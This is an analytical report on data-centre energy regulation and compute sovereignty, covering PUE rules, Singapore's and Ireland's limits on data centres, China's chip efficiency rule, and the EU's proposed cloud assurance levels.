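### The gap in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires data centres to report their energy use. Some cities and states require owners of large buildings to report, and a few data centres fall under these rules. IEA 4E (2025), an international research programme on energy-efficient equipment, found that these schemes together recorded about 3 TWh of data-centre electricity use in 2022. That is less than 2% of the 176 TWh that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the country's data centres used in 2023. Many owners did not comply, and cities classified data centres in different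 ways.

The usual figure for the average American PUE, 1.4 in 2023, comes from the same laboratory's modelling. It may well be accurate, since researchers know a lot about how cooling systems perform. But the model is built from server shipments and typical equipment, so regulators could not use it to identify a badly run site or fine its operator.

The EU's experience suggests that a federal reporting law would be only a start. Congress would need to require owners to report total electricity use, which every operator can measure, and penalise those that fail to report it. Even at European levels of participation, such a scheme would cover far more than the present 2%.

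### Would data centres have improved anyway?

Efficiency was improving before most of these laws existed. DCNN's *2025 ESG Report* (2025) gives the average PUE of data-centre providers as 1.44 in 2019 and 1.38 in 2024. High electricity costs give companies their own reason to save power. For a site with 10 MW of IT power, cutting PUE from 1.5 to 1.3 saves about 17,500 MWh a year, worth €1.75 million at €100 per MWh. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *A Rating Scheme for Data Centres* (2025) therefore calls for regulation to achieve more than the market already does.

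Colocation operators have less market incentive to save electricity because they often pass the bill on to their tenants. In the EU's first reporting round, colocation sites had an average PUE of 1.43, compared with 1.31 for data centres that companies run for their own use. Part of the difference has other causes, such as contracts that require operators to keep spare capacity or cool every room to suit the most demanding customer. A legal limit would probably make the most difference at sites where the company that chooses the cooling system does not pay to run it.

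Average PUE can also fall without any data centre becoming more efficient. Suppose small sites with a PUE of 1.55 and large sites with a PUE of 1.21 each use 10 TWh of IT energy. Their combined PUE is 1.38. If new large sites double that group's IT energy, the combined PUE falls to 1.32, even though the existing sites are no more efficient. Total electricity use rises from 27.6 to 39.7 TWh. Europe is building mostly large sites, so its average PUE will probably fall over the next few years whether or not the new laws work.

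To measure what a law has achieved, researchers would need to follow the same sites over time and compare them with similar sites that the law does not cover. Germany's limit for existing data centres would be a good test case if it takes effect in July 2027 as planned. Researchers could compare German sites that had a PUE above 1.5 in 2025 with similar sites in Poland, which had no such limit in the first years covered by the EU data. France would offer more sites to compare, but it has introduced binding rules of its own since April 2025, according to Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026). Researchers would also need data on individual sites, which the Commission does not publish.

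## Whether efficiency rules limit AI compute

A data centre becomes more efficient when it uses less energy for each unit of work, even if it does more work overall. An operator that halves the energy each task takes but runs three times as many tasks uses 50% more electricity. Most efficiency laws for data centres concern power usage effectiveness (PUE), which does not limit how much computing a site does. People who worry about the pace of AI might still hope that these laws will slow it down, and companies might fear that they will.

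### The argument that efficiency rules slow AI

The argument has three steps:

1. Efficiency rules make data centres more expensive, or stop some of them from operating.
2. Companies therefore build and run less AI compute.
3. With less compute, AI develops more slowly.

Efficiency rules raise some costs. The owner of an old building may have to replace the cooling system or close the site. Closures would probably remove little AI capacity, because the sites most likely to miss a PUE limit are small and old, and few of them suit AI servers.

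It is much less clear that higher costs would lead companies to build less AI compute, because cooling costs little compared with chips. A Blackwell chip and its share of the server draw about 1.8 kW, or 15.8 MWh over a year of constant use. At €100 per MWh, the electricity costs about €2,370 a year at a PUE of 1.5 and €1,890 at 1.2. The chip costs tens of thousands of euros. A company buying chips at that price is unlikely to cancel its order over the cost of better cooling, especially when the cooling saves about €470 per chip each year.

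Less compute would slow AI development, though perhaps less than proportionally, because a developer could cut its least valuable work first or train its models in another country.

### When a better PUE means more computing

If electricity is scarce, an efficiency rule can even increase the amount of computing. Suppose a data centre has a 100 MW grid connection and cannot get a larger one for years. At a PUE of 1.5, it can run 66.7 MW of IT equipment. Improving the PUE to 1.2 raises this to 83.3 MW, so the site can do a quarter more computing with the same type of chip.

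The improvement saves electricity only if the IT load stays the same. In that case the site draws 80 MW instead of 100.

| | PUE | IT power | Facility power | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1.5 | 66.7 MW | 100 MW | about 37,000 |
| After, if the operator uses the whole connection | 1.2 | 83.3 MW | 100 MW | about 46,300 |
| After, if the IT load stays the same | 1.2 | 66.7 MW | 80 MW | about 37,000 |

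Whether a better PUE leads to more computing depends on what limits the site. An operator that uses only about half of its grid connection, as the average data centre seems to, can add servers without improving its PUE. A new AI site that has waited five years for its connection is more likely to use all of it. But to turn a better PUE into more computing, its owner would also have to buy about 9,300 more chips, which are in short supply. Those chips would probably otherwise have gone to another data centre, so the better PUE would affect where computing happens more than the total amount.

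A government that wants an efficiency rule to save electricity could also cap each site's IT power. An operator permitted 66.7 MW of IT equipment could not then use the electricity saved by a better PUE to run more servers. The amount of computing could still grow, however, because the operator could switch to newer chips that do more work per watt.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which cancels some of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost. If an engineer expects a better PUE to save 20 MW and the site saves only 5 MW because customers use more computing, the rebound is 75%. A rebound above 100% means total energy use rises, which is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient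 steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

The growth in data centres' electricity use is consistent with a large rebound. If chips do a third more computation per watt each year and the amount of computing stays the same, their electricity use should fall by a quarter annually. Data centres' electricity use instead grew by about 17% worldwide in 2025. In China, internet data services used 44% more electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while national electricity use grew by 5.2%, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026).

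These figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth. People also use AI more because the models have improved, and use would probably have grown even without better chips.

A sudden drop in the cost of a model gives somewhat better evidence. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing's New Green Rules* (2025) summarises a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance sharply increased their orders for Nvidia's H20 chip in early 2025 because of demand for low-cost models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cheaper AI seems to have led these companies to buy more chips, but they may also have been stockpiling, since the same report mentions fears that the United States would restrict H20 sales.

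PUE rules probably cause only a small rebound through prices. Saving €470 a year on a chip that costs tens of thousands of euros makes AI only slightly cheaper, so few customers would use more of it. Scarce grid power matters more, because an operator that has been waiting for electricity may use every megawatt it saves on cooling to run more servers. In that case, the rule would not reduce its total electricity use.

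### Singapore's pause

Some governments have limited new data centres directly. Singapore stopped approving large ones in 2019 because they were putting too much strain on its energy and land. Since the pause ended in 2022, companies have had to compete for new capacity. The first 80 MW went to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance in 2023, according to Koh (2026) in *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*. Equinix plans to set up its data centre from that round by the end of 2026.

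The second competition opened in December 2025, for at least 200 MW, and attracted more than 20 proposals. In August 2026 the government provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board, lists the main commitments and conditions:

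- At least half of each site's power must come from green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, or solar panels on the building.
- The sites will use liquid cooling and only energy-efficient IT equipment, and must earn the Platinum grade of Green Mark, a certification scheme.
- The operators will bring advanced compute for AI and other technologies to Singapore, and contribute to the economy in other ways, such as joint research with local partners.
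- All four sites will be on Jurong Island, where a low-carbon data-centre park is under development.

Singapore's government sets the amount of new data-centre capacity, and efficiency helps determine which companies get it. An operator with a perfect PUE would still get only 50 MW. Singapore has awarded 280 MW since the pause began and will wait 18 to 24 months before reviewing whether another round is needed. These limits apply to data centres in general more than to AI, and the government may increase AI's share of the new capacity by favouring proposals with advanced compute.

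### Growth across the border in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had almost no data-centre capacity in 2020. By 2024 it had 12 data centres with about 397 MW, nearly 80% of Malaysia's total, and another 899 MW on the way. These figures come from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. According to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), Singapore's pause brought Johor $35 billion in investment from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba.

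Singapore's pause was only one reason projects went to Johor. AMRO also points to Malaysia's cheap electricity and plentiful water, the undersea cables that land in nearby Singapore, and the country's appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese companies. Some of the projects would have gone to Johor anyway, and Singapore might not have had room for the largest ones. Ending the pause did not bring the largest projects back. According to AMRO, Singapore's conditions may be affordable for some smaller operators but are less affordable for the biggest cloud companies.

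Malaysia soon faced problems like those that had led Singapore to stop building data centres. By December 2024 developers had applied for more than 11 GW of power, about 40% of peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Between June and October 2024, Johor rejected around 30% of data-centre applications, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. New electricity tariffs in July 2025 could raise data centres' bills by 10% to 14%.

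Johor then moved to limit data centres' water use. In November 2025 it decided to stop approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres, which can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to The Star's *Malaysia's data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027* reports that it also asked companies to hold off on expanding water cooling until mid-2027.

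The ban on lower tiers may do little to limit AI, because tiers usually describe how much backup equipment a site has, and large cloud companies tend to build above Tier 2. The figure of 50 million litres also looks like an extreme case. Johor has approved only 21.3 million litres a day for all 19 of its operating data centres, about 1% of the state's treated water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). But pressure for stricter rules continues. Residents protested against a data-centre complex in Johor in 2026, and in October a government minister told parliament that states sometimes approve projects without considering the available water, according to Alhadjri's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (2026).

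AMRO still expects Malaysia's capacity to grow from 0.86–1 GW at the end of 2025 to 3–4 GW by 2029. Some investment may now move again, from Malaysia to other countries. Nicholas Tuan of the property firm Savills told Reuters that interest in Thailand was already growing.

### Ireland's connection limits

Ireland restricted grid connections for data centres as their share of the country's electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% by 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium would not be appropriate, but the law firm William Fry concludes in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the strict criteria amounted to one in practice.

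Irish data centres still increased their electricity use by 10%, from 6,973 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). This was probably because companies were still filling sites whose connections they had agreed earlier. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, forecasts that demand already under contract will raise data centres' electricity use by 55%, from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034. Limits on new connections can therefore take a decade or more to stop growth.

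EirGrid's figure for 2025 is well above the official count of 7.7 TWh. Part of the gap may be data centres that Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) missed, because it has to identify them from company names, industry reports and unusually high consumption.

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 direction with a policy that sets out how new data centres can connect. The law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that the main criteria apply to connections above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 MW. A company that wanted to connect a 100 MW data centre would have to do the following:

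- It would provide 100 MW of generation or storage, on site or nearby, and sell its output on the wholesale market.
- It would meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable projects in Ireland, and have six years to get them running. If the site ran at full power all year, this would come to about 701,000 MWh. Wind turbines that produce 35% of their maximum output on average would need a capacity of about 229 MW.
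- It would apply for a specific location, and the grid company would consider whether the network there had room.

These conditions concern where the electricity comes from, and a company that meets them can run as many chips as its connection allows. Three environmental groups object that the policy lets data centres rely on fossil fuels, and the High Court began hearing their challenge in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). In September an Irish parliamentary committee heard that data centres could make up about 35% of the country's electricity demand by 2035 (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026).

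### Did compute fall or move?

Singapore's pause probably reduced the amount of compute in Singapore, but much of it seems to have moved to Johor. The Irish limits may have kept some projects out, and The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reports a lobbyist's complaint that grid delays put off developers. But data centres in Ireland still increased their electricity use, and any new chips they installed did more computation per unit of electricity. Ireland's total compute therefore almost certainly rose, though perhaps by less than it would have without the limits.

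Neither case gives much reason to think that the world's total compute fell. Accelerators are scarce, so a company that cannot install them in one country will usually install them in another. Delays could reduce the total for a while, because chips sit unused until a data centre is ready for them. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were at least three months late in 2025, partly because of residents' objections but also because of problems with grid connections and equipment. If many countries restricted power at the same time, companies might run out of places to install accelerators.

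A national pause can also weaken a government's influence over AI if data centres are built abroad instead. Singapore can set conditions for the 280 MW it has awarded at home, but its officials have no right to inspect a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

### China's efficiency rule and Nvidia's H20

A rule about the efficiency of chips can restrict AI compute more directly than a limit on PUE. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had asked companies to use energy-efficient chips when building or expanding data centres. Nvidia's H20 reportedly did not meet the requirements. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, which limit the performance of the chips it can sell in China. Strict enforcement of the NDRC's requirements would have kept the H20 out of new Chinese data centres.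 China and Hong Kong accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, although not all of that came from the H20.

Chinese officials do not seem to have enforced the rule strictly. According to TrendForce, regulators privately urged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to avoid the H20, but the chip continued to sell well. Some companies got around the rule by replacing older chips with H20s in existing data centres. The business news site Quartz also reports that sales were unaffected at the time. TrendForce describes Nvidia as preparing a modified chip with lower performance in response, whereas Quartz reports that Nvidia had already adjusted the H20.

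A later Financial Times report described support for even less efficient chips. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting large data centres' electricity bills by up to 50%, but only if they ran on domestic chips, according to Zuhair in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency*. The report put Chinese chips at 30% to 50% less efficient than the H20. A chip that does half as much work per kilowatt-hour needs twice as much electricity for the same task, so a 50% discount would bring its power bill down to an H20's.

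Nearly all of this rests on press reports. The Financial Times saw documents about the efficiency rule, but relied on unnamed people for its reports of private advice to companies, weak enforcement and the exclusion of foreign chips from the subsidies. TrendForce's account is third-hand because it came from another newspaper's summary. In a public statement, Nvidia praised the efficiency of its products and called for changes to US export controls. Its revenue figures come from its annual report.

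### Efficiency rules as trade policy

If both Financial Times reports are right, Chinese authorities discouraged a foreign chip for being inefficient and then subsidised domestic chips that were even less efficient. The simplest explanation is that they cared more about replacing imports than about saving energy. The NDRC is a national agency and the subsidies were local, so the policies may not have been coordinated, but both favoured Chinese manufacturers.

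The reports may also have used different measures of efficiency. US controls reduced the H20's operations per second far more than its memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model generates text. The H20 could therefore fail a test of operations per watt and still produce more text per kilowatt-hour than a Chinese chip. Neither TrendForce nor Quartz specifies the NDRC's test. A government could disguise a trade barrier by choosing the measure on which its own manufacturers did best. Publishing the test and applying it to both domestic and foreign chips would make this harder.

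An efficiency rule used in this way can reduce computing. A data centre with a fixed power supply does 30% to 50% less work if it installs chips that are 30% to 50% less efficient than the H20. The reduction comes from worse efficiency, though, and a country with plenty of electricity can make up for it by building more data centres, which the subsidies help to pay for.

China has since begun to regulate the energy use of computing more generally. In May 2026 its industry ministry put computing facilities, alongside steel and cement, on a list of industries whose energy use inspectors supervise. Dialogue Earth reports that computing facilities will face mandatory limits on energy consumption as well as efficiency requirements. China usually limits the energy used per tonne of steel, and if it limits computing in a similar way, total electricity use could keep rising. Two days before the ministry's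 announcement, a cabinet meeting had given computing networks the same importance as water and electricity supply, so the government probably wants more computing.

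## When domestic compute is under national control

Chinese local governments subsidise data centres that use domestic chips, which makes the country less dependent on Nvidia. European officials who call for sovereign compute often worry instead that American companies run most of Europe's cloud services. The word "sovereign" covers at least four things: where a data centre stands, who owns it, who operates it, and who supplies its chips and software. A country can control one of these without controlling the others.

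Strictly defined, sovereign compute is compute that a state can keep using, and keep under its own law, even against another state's wishes. Probably no country's AI data centres fully meet this definition. Most countries buy chips that American companies designed, and those companies rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

### What each kind of control lets a state do

A government might want four powers over a data centre: to compel somebody to act, for example by handing over data; to inspect the site; to keep it running when a foreign government or company wants it to stop; and to deny others its use, such as a customer who breaks the law.

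| Under national control | Compel | Inspect | Keep running | Refuse others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Give orders to anybody on site | Enter the building and examine the machines | Protect the building and its power supply | Close the site or ban a use |
| Ownership | Give orders to the owner, even about sites abroad | See the owner's contracts and accounts | Prevent a sale or closure | Decline to rent to a customer |
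| Operation | Make the operator keep records or hand over data | See which customers use which machines | Rely on staff who know the system and have the passwords | Cut off one customer |
| Chips and software | Attach conditions to sales | Little, unless the products report to their maker | Repair, update and replace equipment | Withhold products from other countries |

Having a data centre on its territory helps a government more with stopping computation than with keeping it running. Police can cut the power to any data centre in the country, but they cannot run a cloud service if the engineers have left and the passwords are held abroad.

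Operating a data centre gives the most precise control. If a hospital and a suspected criminal rent servers in the same hall, the operator can cut off one without the other. Cruzes also describes AI infrastructure sovereignty as operational control, the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act within local limits.

### Overlapping legal claims

More than one state can have a legal claim over the same data centre. A state can apply its law to what happens on its territory (the territorial principle) and to its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle). Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt that stores records for a Kenyan bank. Germany has a claim because of the site, the United States because of the operator, and Kenya because of the bank's customers.

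The US CLOUD Act of 2018 worries European governments most. It lets American authorities demand data from American providers even if the servers are in Europe. The Act concerns access to data, so the US government would use other powers, such as sanctions or export controls, to make a company stop serving a customer. China also requires its companies to comply with requests for data they hold abroad.

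Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim does not always lead to control. The outcome depends on which government can enforce its order, whether the company cooperates and what the governments have agreed with each other. Customers can also protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the key. This is harder for AI work, because chips usually have to decrypt data before processing it.

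### Four difficult cases

A host government can enter and close a foreign-run data centre on its soil, but the operator's home government can also give orders to the company. If their orders conflict, the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's. The host can threaten fines or seizure, which matters to a company with billions of pounds invested there, but a seized data centre may not work without the company's software and staff.

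A data centre with a domestic owner and operator can still run on imported chips. Foreign governments have no easy way to demand its data, and its installed chips will keep working, but the supplier's government can block the next order. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information about the chips.

Some foreign companies sell "sovereign clouds". Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one that lets customers keep their data and metadata in the EU, and Microsoft has a similar boundary for European data (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). These products mainly control where data is kept, since the American parent company must still obey American law. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud in partnership with Google, which supplies much of the technology. French control of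 the operation makes it harder for American authorities to reach customers' data, but S3NS still depends on Google for software updates.

A country can also own compute abroad. In Richardson and colleagues' data, Chinese companies operated 6% of the projects at sites outside China, with only 1% of the investment. These projects were most common in Africa, for example in Ghana and Zambia, and in South Asia. The Chinese government can give these companies orders, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Ghana without Ghana's permission, and Ghana could close the site. A treaty could reduce this risk if the host country promised not to enter or seize the data centre, much as existing treaties protect embassies.

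### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects gives the best available picture of how often location and operation diverge. In mid-2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries. They used Google and industry databases where it found nothing clear, and reviewed the data by hand. They identified existing and planned projects in 123 countries, totalling $360 billion in investment. The table again uses investment as a stand-in for compute, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024.

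| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but they run the largest ones. Some projects have no known operator, partly because developers of planned data centres often have not named one yet. This is a serious gap in the data. Excluding these projects raises the American share of investment to 75%.

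Richardson and colleagues report that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment in their sample, but this counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, the figure is 49%. That is a minimum, because it assumes that all the unidentified operators are domestic. If they were all foreign, the figure would be 85%.

The sample may be skewed. The researchers asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which probably turned up too many prestigious projects with a foreign partner. They also treated Equinix, which mainly rents out space, as the same kind of operator as AWS. The US government could order Equinix to evict a tenant, but Equinix normally couldn't read what is on the tenant's servers.

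Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They start from an estimate that 54% of world capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, so it may not apply to other data centres. The total could also be too high because Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources.

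More recent evidence suggests that foreign companies still dominate. The European Commission reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Stargate campus planned in the United Arab Emirates could reach 5 gigawatts and that its backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

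Many countries have little AI compute to control. In 2024, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of the GPUs offered by public cloud companies worldwide. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the three groups of countries they identified. Countries in the "Compute North" host enough advanced chips to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" host chips suited mostly to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" host almost none. A government in the Compute South therefore has few opportunities to inspect the training of a major model.

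The census sorts countries by where the chips are and leaves out private clusters. A country could therefore belong to the Compute North while American companies operate all its advanced chips.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would also speed up data-centre construction, is the most detailed attempt so far to turn sovereignty into rules that an auditor can check. It would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and Mondaq's legal analysis, *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, gives the expected shares of public-sector work. The share for level 3 is calculated by subtracting the other three from the total.

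| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company, infrastructure and data in the EU | Staff in the EU too | Same as level 2 | Same as level 2 |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed, unless its home country requires early reports of software flaws | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Banned, except for approved countries | Banned |
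| Software | Good cybersecurity | List of all components; audits of foreign code; a plan for replacing it | Same as level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
| Expected share of work | About 70% | About 20% | About 9% | About 1% |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the other levels they would pay an independent auditor, who would examine evidence such as lease contracts, payroll records, access logs and lists of shareholders. The provider would then apply to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. That authority would have 60 days to assess the evidence, and authorities in other member states would have another 60 days to object. If they could not agree, the Commission could make a binding decision. An auditor would review each service every year.

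Ireland would have a large role in this system because the biggest American technology companies have their European base there. The Irish authority would probably assess several of these companies for the whole EU, although Ireland's economy depends heavily on them. Other countries' right to object is therefore an important safeguard.

Member states would have to decide which public activities in areas such as energy, health and defence matter to public order, and which level each one needs. They would have up to 12 months to move a service that didn't meet the required level. Other public bodies would need level 1. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no suitable recognised one existed or if following the rules would cost disproportionately more. European providers have only 15% of the market, so public bodies might use these exceptions often.

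The levels cover location, ownership, operation and software, but the annex leaves out hardware. The servers must be in the EU, but the chips can be designed anywhere, so a service could reach level 3 while running entirely on Nvidia GPUs. The software rule at level 4 might exclude these GPUs because they need Nvidia's own software, whose development Nvidia controls. If auditors apply the rule literally, Europe's most sensitive public services may have no access to the most widely used AI chips.

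### Do the levels discriminate?

American companies can object that the two highest levels depend on who owns a service rather than how well it works. A cloud service with an American parent could have the same encryption and staffing as a French rival and still not qualify for them. According to Mondaq, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has acknowledged that American companies will find these levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force.

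The Commission calls its approach "non-discriminatory" and argues that companies from partner countries can compete if they meet the required level. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* similarly describes the proposal as based on risk and procurement rather than on excluding foreign providers. About 90% of public-sector work would be at the two levels open to foreign-controlled companies, and private customers could generally choose any service.

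Article 18 would also let the Commission approve "associated third countries", whose companies could apply for level 3. An approved country would need to:

- protect personal data to a standard that the EU recognises as adequate;
- have no measures that give it unlawful access to other data through a provider;
- have no power to make a provider disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept;
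- have no measures that hold back state-of-the-art technology;
- keep its own cloud market open to EU companies, and give them equal access to public contracts.

Most of these conditions support the Commission's reply, because they concern what a foreign government could do to European users. The condition about open markets is harder to defend on security grounds, because a country that poses no threat to European data could still fail it by favouring its own companies in public contracts.

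Level 4 is also stricter than an assessment of each country's laws would require, since it bans even companies from approved countries. The best argument for this is that laws can change faster than a defence ministry can move its data. That protection may justify a ban on 1% of public-sector work, but the ban still treats companies differently because of their nationality.

### Does building at home give a country control?

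Supporters of domestic data centres often move from location to control in a few steps:

1. A state has legal authority over data centres on its territory.
2. This authority lets it decide what the data centres do.
3. No other state can overrule its decisions.
4. Whoever controls the compute controls the AI that runs on it.
5. Therefore, building data centres at home gives a country control over AI.

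The territorial principle supports the first premise. The second is only partly true, because a government can close a site much more easily than it can keep one running without the operator. The third is false whenever the owner, operator or supplier has to obey another government.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mondaq reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

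The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Commission officials treated the incident as proof that Europe needed more sovereignty. However, more European data centres would not have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic controls access to the model wherever it runs. European compute would have helped only customers who had another model to run on it, such as one with published weights. The EU's requirement at levels 2 and 3 for a plan to replace foreign software is closer to what users needed, if auditors count AI models as software.

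The incident also makes it harder for the United States to become an associated third country. The order has ended, but the US government still appears to have the power to issue another, which conflicts with the condition about holding back technology.

Building data centres at home gives a government the power to inspect them and shut them down, two of the powers an AI safety regulator needs most. The case for building at home is much weaker if the goal is independence, which requires the government to keep AI services running when a foreign company or state wants to withdraw them.

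### Sovereignty as a product

Companies that sell chips and cloud services have an interest in how governments understand sovereignty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and Yew and colleagues report that the company is working with more than ten governments on it. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The definition leaves out who makes the chips, so a country can meet it with chips bought from Nvidia.

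Yew and colleagues also point out that vendors tell governments that sovereign products will give them control over AI, while Nvidia tells companies that "self-sovereign AI" can help them deal with government scrutiny. At a cloud summit in 2025, France's digital minister called American companies' partnerships in the EU "sovereignty-washing".

The paper compares these sales to the oil concessions of the twentieth century. British and American oil companies in the Middle East took local names and spoke of partnership while keeping control of production. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company negotiated with Iran over complicated royalty formulas, which drew attention away from who should control the oil. Producing countries later won better contracts, but many still could not see enough of the companies' operations to use their new rights.

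The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies extracted something a country already had, whereas AI companies sell it something it lacks. A country can also buy compute elsewhere, but it cannot move an oil field. And a vendor's product can be useful even if its motive is commercial. The most useful lesson is that formal ownership means little if officials cannot see how the system works. Before signing a contract, a government could require the supplier to hand the service over to local engineers for a week to see whether they can run it.

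### The cost of every country building its own

Domestic compute can also cause substantial environmental harm, especially where water is scarce or most electricity comes from fossil fuels. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs in four places. They assumed a PUE of 1.8, so the cluster's 1.31 MW of IT power would require 2.35 MW in total.

| | Carbon dioxide per year (tonnes) | Water per year with evaporative cooling (million litres) |
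|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 | 32.0 |
| India | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| UAE | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| Kenya | 1,964 | 13.7 |

The same cluster in Sweden would emit 412 tonnes, or 3% of the figure for Bangladesh. These rough estimates for hypothetical sites use national averages and assume that the servers draw maximum power all year, which real clusters rarely do.

The UAE cluster would use relatively little water, about as much as 190 residents, who each use more than 500 litres a day. But a 5 GW campus that used the same amount of water per unit of power would need as much water as 400,000 people. Immersing the servers in liquid would cut water use by 98%, according to the model. In Bangladesh, electricity is probably a bigger problem than water, since power rationing is already common.

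Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, minimise environmental harm and keep water and power affordable for its citizens all at once. Their four cases are too few to establish this for every country. Judging by their figures, a rich country with clean power, such as Sweden, could come close to all three. These goals conflict much more sharply in countries like Bangladesh, which have less money, a dirtier grid and frequent floods.

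The paper recommends that such countries adapt small existing models. Adapting one on eight GPUs for a week takes about 1.7 MWh, whereas training a frontier model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 68,850 MWh. This comparison overstates the saving for demanding work, because a small model cannot do everything a frontier model can, but one may be enough for a clinic that needs a model in the local language.

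### Shared and managed dependence

Countries can also share compute. The African Union's AI strategy favours regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 GPUs at peak but only 400 on average. Separate clusters would require 5,000 GPUs in total. If the countries' peaks came at different times, a shared cluster of 3,000 might serve them all, and they could build it where power is clean.

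Sharing replaces dependence on a foreign company with dependence on the host country. If Kenya hosted the cluster, its government could cut off the other four countries. An agreement could guarantee each country a share of the computing time and access for its inspectors, but the others would still have to trust Kenya to honour it. The proposed EU Act would set up a voluntary sharing scheme called the EuroCloud Federation, in which public bodies could rent spare capacity to each other at cost. They would have to own the hardware themselves or through a body they control, and all would be subject to EU law.

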